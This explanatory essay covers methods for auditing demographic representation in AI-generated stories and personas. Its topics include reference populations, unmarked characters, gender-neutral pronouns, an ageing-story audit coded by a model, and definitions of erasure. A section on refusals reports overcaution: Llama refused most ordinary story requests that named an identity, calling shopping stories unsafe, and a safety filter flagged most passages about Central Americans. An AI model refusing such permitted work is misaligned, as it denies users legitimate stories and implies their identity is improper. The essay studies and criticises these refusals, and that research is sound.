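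Suppose a model writes 1,000 personas of software developers, of whom 500 are White, 250 Asian, 150 Hispanic and 100 Black. These numbers are invented, but the labour and population figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Software developers are a convenient example because few are Hispanic, so the double counting is small in the labour figures, though it remains in the population figures.

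| Group | Personas | Share of real developers | Ratio | Share of population aged 25+ | Ratio | Equal share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 54.6% | 0.92 | 77.3% | 0.65 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Asian | 25% | 36.2% | 0.69 | 6.7% | 3.7 | 25% | 1.0 |
| Hispanic | 15% | 6.0% | 2.5 | 16.6% | 0.90 | 25% | 0.6 |
| Black | 10% | 6.5% | 1.5 | 12.7% | 0.79 | 25% | 0.4 |

Each group is over-represented by at least one reference and under-represented by another, and Asian developers also match the third exactly. A company defending these 100 personas could say that their share of Black developers is 50% higher than in the real workforce, while a critic could say that the same share is 60% lower than an equal share.

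### The case for each reference

Labour statistics are a suitable comparison when a prompt asks for a worker in a named job, because they can show whether a model exaggerates a group's share of that job. If half of real housekeepers are Hispanic, a model that makes half its housekeepers Hispanic has not exaggerated their share. But the figures include the effects of past and present discrimination, as van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that matches the figures repeats those effects. The researchers cite evidence that young people are less likely to consider a career if they don't see anyone like themselves in it. The tables by occupation also have no non-binary category and no figures for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, and occupational data can't be used to decide who should appear in a love story.

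Using the national population as the target avoids building in the segregation of the job market, and it works for stories about any subject. It is less realistic, however, because it sets the same mix for every job. An accurate portrayal of software developers would count as a fivefold over-representation of Asian people. Small groups also remain almost invisible, since a group with 0.5% of the population would account for about one in 200 characters, and most readers would never meet one of its members.

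Comparing counts with equal shares requires no outside data and does not make a group's visibility depend on its size. HELM, a set of tests for language models that Stanford researchers released in 2022, counts words associated with each group in a model's output and calculates the total variation distance from equal shares. For the invented developers above, the distance calculated from group labels would be 25%, meaning that a quarter of them would have to change group to make the shares equal.

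The result depends on how many groups the researcher lists. If the list also included Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people of more than one race, an equal share would fall from 25% to 14.3%. With the same personas, the invented model's Hispanic developers would then be slightly over-represented instead of 40% short. Equal shares can also produce improbable scenes. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a boardroom where nearly all the executives are women of colour, and warn that such images can signal inclusion without reflecting anybody's experience.

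*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) treats evenness more formally, defining diversity, roughly, as the average rarity of the members of a set. One way to calculate it is to sort the outputs into subgroups and measure how evenly they are spread, as the equal-shares comparison does. This method treats all members of a subgroup as equally rare, so 250 varied Asian developers would score no better than 250 near-copies. Rios-Sialer proposes first measuring what is normal for a model in a given context, and then how far each output departs from it. The people affected decide which differences matter, because no single definition of diversity suits every purpose.

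The context can be as narrow as the opening words of a story. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. When the opening didn't indicate the nurse's gender, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Same-sex couples were more common when the opening made the nurse male. A researcher checking whether the model includes enough same-sex couples therefore has to decide whether to compare nurses with a reference as one group or separately by gender. The overall share could match the reference even if nearly all the same-sex couples involved a male nurse.

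Existing fiction is the most useful reference for finding out what a model adds, because only a comparison with human-written text can show whether the model is exaggerating a pattern or copying it. But it is a poor standard of fairness, because a model that perfectly imitated American prime-time drama from 1973 would make about three-quarters of its characters men.

A count can also be compared with the makeup of the model's own users. This makes sense for local uses, since India's national average for Scheduled Tribes would suit neither Odisha nor Tamil Nadu. But the developer must know or guess who is asking. If the software adjusts its characters to each user's background, people may mostly read about their own group. A child from a small minority in a town where nearly everyone else is from one group may also find no one like herself in stories written for that town.

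Software could let users choose what the count is compared with. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that tools for generating personas show four to eight at a time, compare them with a stated reference and warn the user when a group falls below a chosen minimum. With so few personas, chance would trigger many of the warnings. A group that makes up 12.8% of the workforce would be missing from about a third of all sets of eight, even if the model matched the workforce exactly.

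## Characters whose identity is never stated

The models had to fill in an ethnicity field in the personas for 41 occupations, but many characters in stories have no stated race, religion or sexual orientation, and some are never given a pronoun. A researcher who counts groups has to decide how to treat these characters. The same goes for characters without names, whom a name-based count misses, and for families in Indian stories that never mention caste.

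### Why "a doctor" may seem to be a White man

Gillespie (2024), in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, uses weddings to illustrate the linguistic idea of markedness. People say "gay wedding" but not "straight wedding", so "wedding" alone suggests a bride and a groom. Similarly, if speakers specify race or gender only when a doctor is Black or a woman, listeners learn to expect that someone described only as "a doctor" is neither. A doctor in a story can therefore come across as White, male and straight without being described that way. Such a doctor is an unmarked character, meaning that the story does not state the character's group and readers may assume it is the dominant one.

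AAIHS's *The Reality of Imaginary Whiteness* points out that the Harry Potter books describe Dean Thomas and Blaise Zabini as Black, while readers assume other characters are White without being told.

Experiments support the idea for gender. *The Three Bears Are All Boys* (DeLoache, Cassidy and Carpenter, 1987) found that mothers looking at picture books with their small children referred to 95% of the characters of indeterminate gender as male. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* (Renström, 2025) reviews an experiment in which people read about a job candidate and then chose a photograph of who they thought it was. Those who read "the applicant", or singular "they" in English, chose men more often than chance would predict. Those who read "he/she" or the Swedish neutral pronoun "hen" chose men and women about equally often.

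The evidence on race is weaker. In *The impact of Kamala Harris's social identities during the 2024 presidential election*, some participants read about a politician whose race and gender were not stated. Of these, 65.5% said they had imagined a man, 51.7% a White person, and 41.4% a White man. About 59% of Americans are White, so these readers did not picture White politicians unusually often. The text gave the politician qualifications like Harris's, which may have affected what they pictured. Direct questions may also miss an assumption that leaders are White. *Are Leaders Still Presumed White by Default?* reports three experiments with 1,316 people, in which the link between leaders and Whiteness did not appear when researchers asked about it directly.

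### Five minority characters in 100 stories

Imagine 100 stories with one main character each. Five state that the character belongs to a minority, 15 state that the character belongs to the majority, and 80 state neither. The last column of the table assumes that the minority is 10% of the population.

| What the researcher does with the 80 | Minority share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
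| Counts them as majority characters | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% | 0.5 |
| Leaves them out | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% | 2.5 |
| Treats them as unknown | between 5 ÷ 100 and 85 ÷ 100, or 5–85% | 0.5 to 8.5 |

Depending on how characters of unstated identity are counted, the same stories can appear to under-represent the minority by half, over-represent it two and a half times, or leave the question open. The second result comes from leaving those characters out, as Mickel and colleagues did when they discarded biographies without gendered words. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), an audit of stories about 106 occupations, infers gender from characters' names and leaves out names that are split almost evenly between men and women.

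The 25% is hard to trust because of markedness, the tendency to mention minority identities more often than majority ones. Suppose a human author had ten minority characters and 90 majority characters in mind, and mentioned the identity of half the first group but only a sixth of the second. The stories would identify five characters as minority and 15 as majority, and leaving out the other 80 would raise the minority share from 10% to 25%. The figure also comes from only 20 stories, so allowing for chance alone, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

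No further research can uncover the identities of the 80 characters, just as none can uncover the race of a generated Sarah. Researchers can, however, ask readers how they imagined these characters. If readers imagined eight of the 80 as minority characters, the perceived minority share would be 13%. If an auditor publishes all three counts (5, 15 and 80), others can calculate whichever share they need.

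### Four hundred love stories

Gillespie had to make this choice about couples. In spring 2023, Gillespie sent five prompts 50 times each to ChatGPT, Google Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI, "balanced" and "creative". One prompt asked for a story about two people who meet, fall in love and live happily ever after. Another asked for one about a couple whose parents object to their marriage. Neither prompt mentioned gender or sexual orientation.

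Gillespie coded a couple as straight if the story called one partner "he" and the other "she". Couples without a full set of pronouns counted as "presumably straight" if their names and the plot resembled those of the straight couples. Some couples had neither names nor pronouns, and Gillespie left these undetermined.

| | Happily ever after | Parents object |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 177 | 125 |
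| Presumably straight | 20 | 46 |
| Undetermined | 0 | 28 |
| Queer | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 198 | 200 |

How unclear couples are counted makes little difference here, because most couples are clear. In the second set, queer couples are 0.5% of all 200 stories and 0.8% of the 126 in which the coding is certain. The share could reach 37.5% only if all 74 unclear couples were queer, which nobody who read the stories would believe. One story about Alex, a software engineer, and Lena, a graphic designer, refers to them only as "they", so Alex could be a woman. Gillespie argues that this slight ambiguity "does no real political work".

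Identity also affected the plots. In the one story about a queer couple whose parents objected to the relationship, they objected because the couple was queer. Sexual orientation was not the reason for the objection in any of the other 199 stories.

The usual gender of an unmarked character depends on the subject of the story. When the prompt was about somebody who faces discrimination at work and goes home to cook, 195 of the 200 main characters were women.

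Another prompt, which used no pronouns, asked for a short biography of Riley, who was bullied in high school. Of the 197 answers, 90 called Riley "they", 43 "he" and 12 "she", and 52 used few or no pronouns. Riley is therefore male in 22% of all the answers, but in 78% of the 55 that used "he" or "she". The share of non-binary Rileys also depends on the coding rule. It is 46% if "they" is enough, but could be close to zero under the rule that Mickel and colleagues used, which also requires an explicit term such as "non-binary".

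The tools used pronouns so differently that an average across them would not describe any one of them. Bard produced nearly every "he" and "she", while ChatGPT and balanced Bing mostly used "they". Most of the answers that avoided pronouns came from creative Bing, which repeated the name so persistently that it twice produced "Rileyself". Gillespie thinks this almost certainly results from developers' attempts to deal with the politics of pronouns, although only the companies could confirm it. Gender identity was not the reason for the bullying in any of the answers.

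Gillespie does not offer these tallies as statistics, and companies have since replaced all the models. But each set of about 200 stories had only one queer couple, so the finding that such couples are mostly missing does not depend on fine distinctions in how the stories were coded.

### Bears, cats and "it"

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) studied how newer models avoid gender, on a much larger scale. They gave six models the beginning of a story in which an animal says that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They collected 50 answers for each combination of seven animals, four places and two or three temperature settings per model, for a total of 23,800 stories. They then used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal. For comparison, they had 1,327 stories that readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, wrote from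 almost the same prompt.

The next table combines stories that used "it" or "they" with stories that only repeated the animal's name. The last column gives the share of animals called "she" among those called "he" or "she".

| Writer | No gender | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
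| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Human readers | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Only 513 stories had a female animal, and 9,673 had a male one. More than half of the females were cats, including all nine of Mistral's. The 513 may be an overcount, because in a hand-checked sample, a fifth of the stories that the software labelled feminine were not. If that error rate holds throughout, the true share of stories with a female animal is about 1.7%. Only two of the neutral stories used singular "they" for an animal, so these stories did not make non-binary characters visible either.

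Finkley and colleagues argue from these figures that "neutrality bites". Nearly all the characters who do get a gender are male, so few females appear in the stories, even though a model that writes "it" instead of "he" seems to have avoided bias. The researchers think heavy use of neutral language may even make the bias worse. They want developers to spread genders more evenly across characters, and auditors to count neutral characters without treating neutrality as the goal.

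It is well established that the models write almost no female animals, but there is less evidence that leaving out gender makes this worse. OLMo left out gender most often but had the second-highest share of female animals, and GPT-5.1 left it out least often but had one of the lowest. The human comparison also covers only stories in which the animal goes to a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female and 31.6% were male, both lower than the shares in people's stories. If the models had left out gender only as often as people did, and had kept their own ratio of "she" to "he", the female share would have risen to 4.3%, still far below the human share of 13.4%. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the models' preference for "he".

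This calculation assumes that "it" replaces "he" and "she" at the same rate, which may be wrong. People made cats female more often than any other animal, and in the river stories the models left 88.6% of cats without a gender, while people left 52.7%. In such cases "it" may well replace "she" more often than "he".

It is also uncertain whether developers contributed to models leaving out the animals' gender. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained models to be neutral as a safeguard, although the researchers had chosen animal stories partly because they expected developers to have overlooked such stories. "It" is an ordinary English pronoun for an animal, and people left out gender nearly half the time.

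### Defaults in English and Swedish

Pronouns are easy to count, but a reader may have to infer a character's race or religion from details in the story. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund's *We Don't Talk About That* (2024) looked for such details in stories by Meta's Llama 2, which wrote in English, and GPT-SW3, a Swedish model. Some prompts asked for a story about "someone" or "a person", and others named an identity, such as "a Muslim woman". The researchers used software to find words that tend to occur together, then closely read the 25 texts most typical of each of three gender categories in each language.

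The researchers conclude that the models usually treated "a person" as a man who was probably also White, straight, Christian and cisgender (not transgender). Llama instead wrote "she" more often than "he", but the other defaults remained. The most common names in both languages were Sarah and John. In the English wedding stories that the researchers read, every couple was a bride and a groom, and the bride typically wore white. A single such detail proves little about a character. The researchers also don't report how many stories had these details, so nobody can turn the finding into a presence count.

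The study also found that when prompts explicitly described characters as cisgender, the usual case, both models often gave them plots about self-acceptance or the fear of being different, which are more typical of stories about transgender people. Llama used "they" both for non-binary characters and for characters whose gender the story never stated, so a researcher who treated every "they" as non-binary would have miscounted many characters.

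### Whether silence leaves room for every reader

According to Renström, the publishers of a 2012 Swedish children's book that called its main character by the gender-neutral pronoun "hen" argued that gendered pronouns hold children back and that any child could identify with this character. In Lit Hub's *Waiting for the Day That Characters Don’t Default to White*, a novelist describes leaving ethnicity out of some short stories so that readers can imagine what they wish. Leaving a trait unstated also keeps a character from being reduced to it, as happens when a gay man's conversations are all about being gay.

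The evidence on whether readers use this freedom is mixed. Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, found that French nouns without a gender marking still made readers think of men somewhat more readily than of women. But they also cite an experiment in which people who read neutral descriptions of a group estimated that 49–50% of its members were women. The Swedish publishers may have been right about "hen", which did not lead readers to picture a man, but the same claim would be doubtful for English "they".

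If most readers imagine the same kind of person when a character's identity is unstated, readers who differ from that person gain little from the omission. One participant in *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, an interview study of disabled people who use AI, is a Black woman who had asked about diabetes without mentioning her race. She said the seemingly neutral answer "does not relate to me". She was asking for information, but a reader of fiction could react the same way.

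Gillespie adds that visibility also matters for people outside a group. In Gillespie's tests, the tools always wrote a love story about two men when asked for one. But people who are indifferent or hostile to gay couples will not ask, so they will meet such couples only in stories where the prompt didn't specify the couple's genders. If the story doesn't indicate them either, these readers have no reason to think the couple is gay.

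Revealing a character's identity late in the story may be a compromise. Salon's *Can you identify?* (2012) describes an experiment in which some readers learned only late in a story that the main character was gay. They had more favourable attitudes towards gay people than the other readers, and were less likely to see stereotypically gay traits in the character. This is evidence for delaying the information, not for leaving it out.

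Neutral wording is easier to defend when a model rewrites an existing text than when it invents a character, because a guess about gender could be wrong about the person described. *ProText* (2026), a test of whether models misgender people, accepts words such as "individual" when the original does not state a gender. A model inventing a character can choose the gender, so it does not need to avoid "she" for the sake of accuracy.

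### Refusals belong in the results

In the study by Devinney and colleagues, Llama refused or partly refused 3.9% of requests for a story when the prompt named no identity. The rate was far higher when the prompt named one, at 55.4% overall, and ranged from 9.8% for "a man" to 92.2% for "a white Christian". Many refusals described the request as inappropriate or unsafe, although the prompts were about ordinary subjects such as going shopping.

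Llama refused requests about White men and women more often than requests about Black men and women, so minorities were not always the most affected. The researchers suggest that because people rarely specify these majority identities, naming them draws extra attention to identity, a subject that the model's training discourages. They consider the refusals harmful in themselves, because users who ask for a story about someone like themselves are given the impression that their identity is risky or improper. GPT-SW3 refused less often, but one of its answers was that it could not write about non-binary people "since they are not real".

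Dropping refusals can also distort a portrayal audit. Each phrase appeared in 153 English requests, but after refusals were dropped, 138 clear answers remained for "a man" and only 12 for "a white Christian". If all 12 were respectful, an auditor who looked only at completed stories would report that the model always portrayed white Christians respectfully, even though it almost always declined to write about them.

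Keeping refusals in the data does not help if the scoring method cannot recognize them. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested seven bias measures, three using word lists and four using language models as judges, on two sets of 360 responses, including refusals. One word list scored refusals as free of bias, which made the gap between nationalities look smaller. Another seemed to detect the gap, but only because it lists "can" as an offensive word and the refusals contained "can't". The judges either flagged most responses or rated refusals as unbiased. None of the seven measures identified the difference in refusal rates, which an auditor could have found by counting refusals.

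Of Gillespie's 1,000 requests, 46 produced no text, and 41 of these were for a news article about a White man and a Black man in a dispute, the only prompt that named race. All 41 refusals came from Bing, whose creative mode wrote only 14 of its 50 articles. Gillespie writes in the main text that the usual explanation was to avoid racially charged topics or offence. But the notes attribute 22 of the refusals to a rule against news about hypothetical events, and only ten to harm, offence or racial tension. The format of the request may therefore have caused more refusals than the mention of race.

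Separate filters can block text that a model would write. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard, a program that screens text for unsafe content, flagged 95.9% of passages mentioning Central Americans and 26.2% of those mentioning other groups. In a sample of 500 sentences, human annotators would have kept 91.3% of what such programs flagged.

Audits need separate categories for evasions. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) distinguishes a missing pronoun from a wrong one, so a model cannot improve its score for correct pronouns by leaving them out. Requests for clarification are harder to classify. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counts them as refusals because the model has not done the task. Gillespie, by contrast, suggests that models could ask users about their characters before writing, which would remind users that the usual case is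 not the only one. If a developer adopted this suggestion, an audit that counted questions as refusals would show a rise in refusals.

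## Stories about ageing, where one audit both counts and reads

A story that never gives its main character's age may still mention a first job, a teenage son or a pension, so readers can often guess it. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used such clues to count main characters by age, and also examined how the stories portrayed younger and older people.

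Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B were asked for 500-word stories on 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking, rising prices, making friends and career growth. Each prompt ended with "for a younger adult", "for an older adult" or "for a person", the last of which leaves age open. Each model answered every prompt three times, producing 594 stories, 198 for each ending. A story "for an older adult" could also mean one that an older adult would enjoy reading, but the models mostly gave the main character the age in the prompt.

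### Similarity as a substitute for counting

One of the study's measures estimates the default age without identifying anyone's age. It compares texts by their embeddings, the same kind of number lists that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used to compare personas. For each model and subject, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the three younger-adult stories and, separately, those of the three older-adult stories. They then compared each "person" story with both averages:

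Default-age lean = cos(story, younger-adult average) − cos(story, older-adult average)

Here cos is cosine similarity. A story with a similarity of 0.88 to the younger-adult average and 0.83 to the older-adult average has a lean of +0.05, so it reads more like the stories about younger adults. The mean lean was +0.043, and it was positive for every subject except current politics. The mean lean was +0.029 for Gemini, +0.042 for GPT-5 and +0.060 for Llama.

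The lean can't replace a presence count, because sets of stories with different characters can have the same mean lean. Ten stories at +0.043 each have the same mean as nine at +0.06 and one at −0.11, but only the second set may include an older person. Similarity also depends on setting, plot and tone. The typical main character in the "person" stories was 29 years old for GPT-5 and 29.5 for Llama, yet Llama's lean was more than 40% larger.

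The result also depends on which groups the researchers include in the comparison. An earlier study of generated pictures, *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), compared "a person" with men, women and people of nonbinary gender in much the same way. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, applied the idea to age, with a middle-aged option. They had five models write a character's reply in 100 social situations, with and without a stated age. In four of the five, the reply with no stated age was closest to the middle-aged one. These were lines of dialogue, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about stories, but a comparison with only young and old could not have shown it. A middle option is also more likely to be the closest match because it is likely to differ less from any given text than the extremes do.

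### How old the main characters are

For an actual count, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, estimate the main character's age in every story.

| Prompt | Median age | Middle half of ages | Aged 40–59 | Age stated in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adult | 23 | 20–24 | 0% | 66% |
| Person | 30 | 27–34 | 6% | 24% |
| Older adult | 72 | 67–75 | 2% | 74% |

Of the 198 "person" stories, about 12 had a main character aged 40 to 59 and 15 had one aged 60 or over. The other 86% were about people under 40. Sojib and colleagues do not compare these shares with a population, but people aged 40 to 59 are roughly a third of American adults, which would give a representation ratio of about 0.2. Many of the story subjects involve work, but that doesn't explain the gap, since middle-aged people are an even larger share of workers.

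All 15 older characters came from Gemini, and they appeared in 23% of its "person" stories. GPT-5 and Llama produced none in 132 such stories. Some of Gemini's older characters may be versions of one stock character, because it named 64 of its 66 main characters Arthur in the older-adult stories. It also used the name for 21 main characters in the "person" stories, including some younger men.

The researchers also calculated where the "person" stories fall between the other two sets:

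Default position = (median age for "person" − median for younger) ÷ (median for older − median for younger)

With the medians in the table, this is (30 − 23) ÷ (72 − 23), or 14%. The researchers calculated this percentage separately for each model and subject, and the average was 23%. The result was below 50% for all 22 subjects, which they take as evidence of a young default. But the halfway point between 23 and 72 is 47.5, so a model that made every character 45 would also fall below 50%. Only the count by age band shows that middle-aged people are missing. Changing the exact limits of the band would make little difference, because at most about a quarter of the "person" characters were 35 or older.

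### Who solves the problem and who helps

Claude also recorded who mainly solved the central problem in each story and whether anyone gave the main character substantial help. The next table shows the share of stories in which the main character solved the problem.

| Model | Younger adult | Person | Older adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 68% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 59% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 76% | 33% |
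| All three | 57% | 68% | 46% |

The overall gap between younger and older characters was not statistically significant, and nearly all of it came from Llama. The pattern was more consistent for characters from the "person" prompts, who solved their own problems more often than younger or older characters in all three models. The researchers did not test this difference. Naming an age at either end of adulthood may lead a model to write about someone who needs help, such as a beginner with a mentor or a grandmother with a patient grandson.

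In the older-adult stories, a younger person helped the main character in 55% of cases and someone of about the same age in only 8%. In the younger-adult stories, an older person helped in 30% of cases and someone of about the same age in about 30%. Adding the two kinds of help gives about 63% for older characters and 60% for younger ones, so older characters received help about as often, but seldom from friends or colleagues their own age. In GPT-5's stories, people their own age never helped them and younger people did in 76% of cases, yet they solved the central problem as often as younger characters did.

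### Kind stories that take decisions away

These categories record that somebody helped, but not whether the older person wanted the help or kept control. To study this, the researchers read 144 of the stories about younger or older adults, including at least one for every combination of model, subject and age group.

The audit looked partly for benevolent ageism, which treats older people warmly but assumes they are less capable. One statement used to measure it, from a questionnaire in *Ageism and Behavior Change During a Health Pandemic*, is that older people should always be offered help, even if they don't ask for it. Hostile ageism includes the belief that old people are a drain on the economy. In *EXPANDING BENEVOLENT AGEISM*, Sublett and Bisconti (2019) surveyed 135 people aged 65 and over about patronizing treatment. In the respondents' answers, unwanted help, protective treatment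 and condescending endearments formed separate categories.

In one of GPT-5's stories, a grandson enlarges the text in his grandmother's transport app and teaches her how to use it. In one of Gemini's, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad". Both stories have a younger helper, so a coder could put them in the same category, but only the father has a decision about his own life made for him. In another story, a refrigerator locks a drawer to protect its owner.

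Sojib and colleagues do not report in how many stories older people have decisions taken away from them, or how often this happens to younger people. Their examples of lost control all come from stories about automated systems, where such plots may be common whatever the character's age. This was also the only subject for which they read all three stories from each model.

Praise can also imply low expectations, as with the compliments in *Marked Personas*. Llama's Margaret is eager for a new career "despite her age", and a woman in one of GPT-5's stories learns to speak confidently "without apologizing for her age". Both succeed, but the wording makes their success sound surprising. *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (2025) had similarly found that models' answers to questions about ageing mentioned ageist stereotypes even when they showed no explicit bias.

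The researchers left the "person" stories out of this close reading, so it could not have shown that middle-aged people were missing. Someone who only read the stories might also have concluded that older characters usually depend on others to solve their problems, which the counts for Gemini and GPT-5 do not support.

### What blinding the coder achieves

Claude coded each story in a separate session, without being told which model or prompt had produced it. This kept it from copying the age group from the prompt or favouring a particular model. It also helps that Claude comes from a different company than the three models that wrote the stories, because models tend to prefer their own writing. *Same question, different history* (2026) lists this among several biases.

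But the age group is often clear from the stories themselves, since 74% of those about older adults state an age. Claude's instructions also said that the study was about age representation. On the same form, Claude had to list age stereotypes, including dependence on others, and to give the character's age before recording who solved the problem. Claude could therefore have judged the same plot differently for a woman of 72 than for a woman of 25.

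### When the clue is itself a stereotype

Three-quarters of the "person" stories state no age. For these, Claude's instructions were to estimate one from career stage, family, retirement or school, and never to leave the answer blank. Retirement is reasonable evidence because it depends partly on legal rules about age. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) excludes retirement eligibility from its definition of age stereotyping for this reason.

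Career stage is a weaker clue to age. If a woman in a story starts an accounting course, a coder may put her age at 26, though she could as easily be 50. Each such guess removes a possible middle-aged character from the count, and the coder's assumption that learning is for the young then looks like a finding about the stories. A coder might also decide that a man is 70 because online banking makes him nervous, and his story would then seem to show that models associate old age with trouble using technology. The comparison of younger and older characters largely avoids this problem because the researchers grouped those stories by prompt, not by estimated age.

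The median age was also 30 among the "person" stories that state an age, which is good evidence that the typical character is young. It is weaker evidence that 6% of characters are middle-aged, because only about 48 stories state an age and the researchers do not give the middle-aged share among them. If human readers would judge one in five of the other 150 characters to be middle-aged where Claude classed them as young, the share would rise from 6% to about 21%.

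People also find age hard to code. In *S-VoCAL*, Berthe-Pardo, Michel and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators sort 293 characters from novels into children, teenagers, adults and seniors. Their agreement was 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike Claude, the annotators could leave uncertain cases blank.

### Checks on a language model's coding

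Sojib and colleagues did not compare Claude's codes with human ones, leaving that to future research. The comparison would not have been a large task, because the 198 "person" stories together are about as long as a novel.

Research on other texts gives some reason to trust recent models as coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and clearer instructions increased agreement.

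Labels that show good agreement on individual texts can still lead to a wrong conclusion about groups. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 2,361 hypotheses using labels from 18 models. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, most often when a result was close to the threshold of significance. In the ageing study, if Claude had wrongly denied older characters credit for solving the problem in just 5% of their stories, that would account for nearly half of the 11-point gap with younger characters. The default towards young characters is a much larger effect, so it would take more labelling mistakes to overturn it.

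Karjus (2026), in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, argues that coding without outside validation is less well established but not automatically invalid, and recommends checking accuracy separately for each group being compared. For the ageing study, people who have not seen Claude's answers should estimate ages in the "person" stories, with "can't tell" as an option, and the researchers should report agreement for each age band.

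A high percentage of agreement is not enough when a category is rare. If two coders each labelled a random 6% of characters middle-aged, they would agree on 89% of all characters by chance:

Chance agreement = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.89

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Even 94% agreement would then give a kappa of only about 0.47.

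*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) proposes repeating the coding with other models and reworded instructions. Doing so here would show how much the results depend on one set-up, but it would not detect an assumption that all the models share, and Karjus warns that models from different companies can make the same mistakes. A more direct test for age stereotypes is to change only the character's age in a finished story, for example from 72 to 32, and have the model code it again. If its answer about who solved the problem changes, the model is responding to the character's age and not to the plot.

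## When a low count amounts to erasure

In the stories that left age open, people aged 40 to 59 had a representation ratio of about 0.2. In GPT-4 Turbo's baseline stories set in Uttar Pradesh, the ratio for Scheduled Castes was 0.3. Middle-aged characters fall further short of their share of the population, but calling the Scheduled Caste result erasure is much easier to defend because of the history of caste, which the counts don't measure. Researchers disagree about what besides a low count is needed to call a result erasure, and some findings meet only some of their definitions.

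### Measuring something nobody can observe

A measurement has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A mathematics test written in difficult English partly tests reading, so it has poor construct validity. Giving it to more pupils or marking it more carefully would not fix this.

Nobody can observe erasure directly, so researchers have to infer it from something they can observe, such as the names in a set of stories. Liu and colleagues therefore separate conceptualization, which is deciding what erasure would be in a particular setting, from operationalization, which is deciding how to measure it. Researchers who skip the first step cannot check whether their measure captures erasure.

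A presence count can fail as a measure of erasure. It can change for trivial reasons, as when a model spells "Sarah" without the "h" and the measured White share falls. A group can also be counted often and still be erased, as in the stories about death in Odisha that had many tribal characters but named no actual tribe.

### The six components

Liu and colleagues define erasure as the de-emphasis of a target, compared with an alternative that does less to continue an undesirable pattern. Their main example is a news summary that reports that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". It illustrates all six components of the definition:

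- The target is whoever or whatever may have been erased, in this case the role of the police in the man's death.
- The object of analysis is the place where researchers look for erasure, here the summary.
- The background conditions are social or historical patterns that ought not to continue, such as news media playing down police violence.
- The base knowledge is the information that the object should reflect, here the original article. A summary can't erase a fact that the article never mentioned.
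- The alternative is a better version, such as "police officers shot and killed him".
- The de-emphasis is the difference between the two versions, here a phrase that hides who fired.

Whether an omission counts as erasure often depends on the background conditions. In another example, a system summarized an article about thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers and robbed tourists. The summary left out that the victims included Chilean and Chinese visitors and that witnesses described the thieves as southern European. Liu and colleagues could identify a target and a de-emphasis, but they did not call the omission erasure because they knew of no harmful pattern that it would continue.

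The next table applies the definition to one low count from each of four studies: Shieh and colleagues on American stories, Seth and colleagues on caste, Mickel and colleagues on occupational biographies, and Sojib and colleagues on ageing. "Implied" marks a component that the researchers did not state explicitly but that can be inferred from how they measured the shortfall.

| | American stories | Caste in India | Occupational biographies | Ageing |
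|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Racial, gender and sexual minorities | Scheduled Castes and other marginalized castes | Non-binary people | People aged 40–59 |
| Object of analysis | Stories in which nobody depends on anybody | Stories about births, weddings and deaths | Texts about people in 63 occupations | Stories "for a person" |
| Background conditions | Technology that amplifies existing inequalities | Caste hierarchy and discrimination | Implied: treating everyone as male or female | Ageism towards older people |
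| Base knowledge | Implied: who lives in the United States | Implied: who lives in each state | Implied: who does these jobs | Implied: how old adults are |
| Alternative | Implied: shares that match the census | Implied: shares that match the state's population | Implied: about 1.6% of characters | Implied: a typical age midway between young and old |
| De-emphasis | Representation ratios below 1 | Shares below those in the population | No such characters from two of three models | 6% of main characters |

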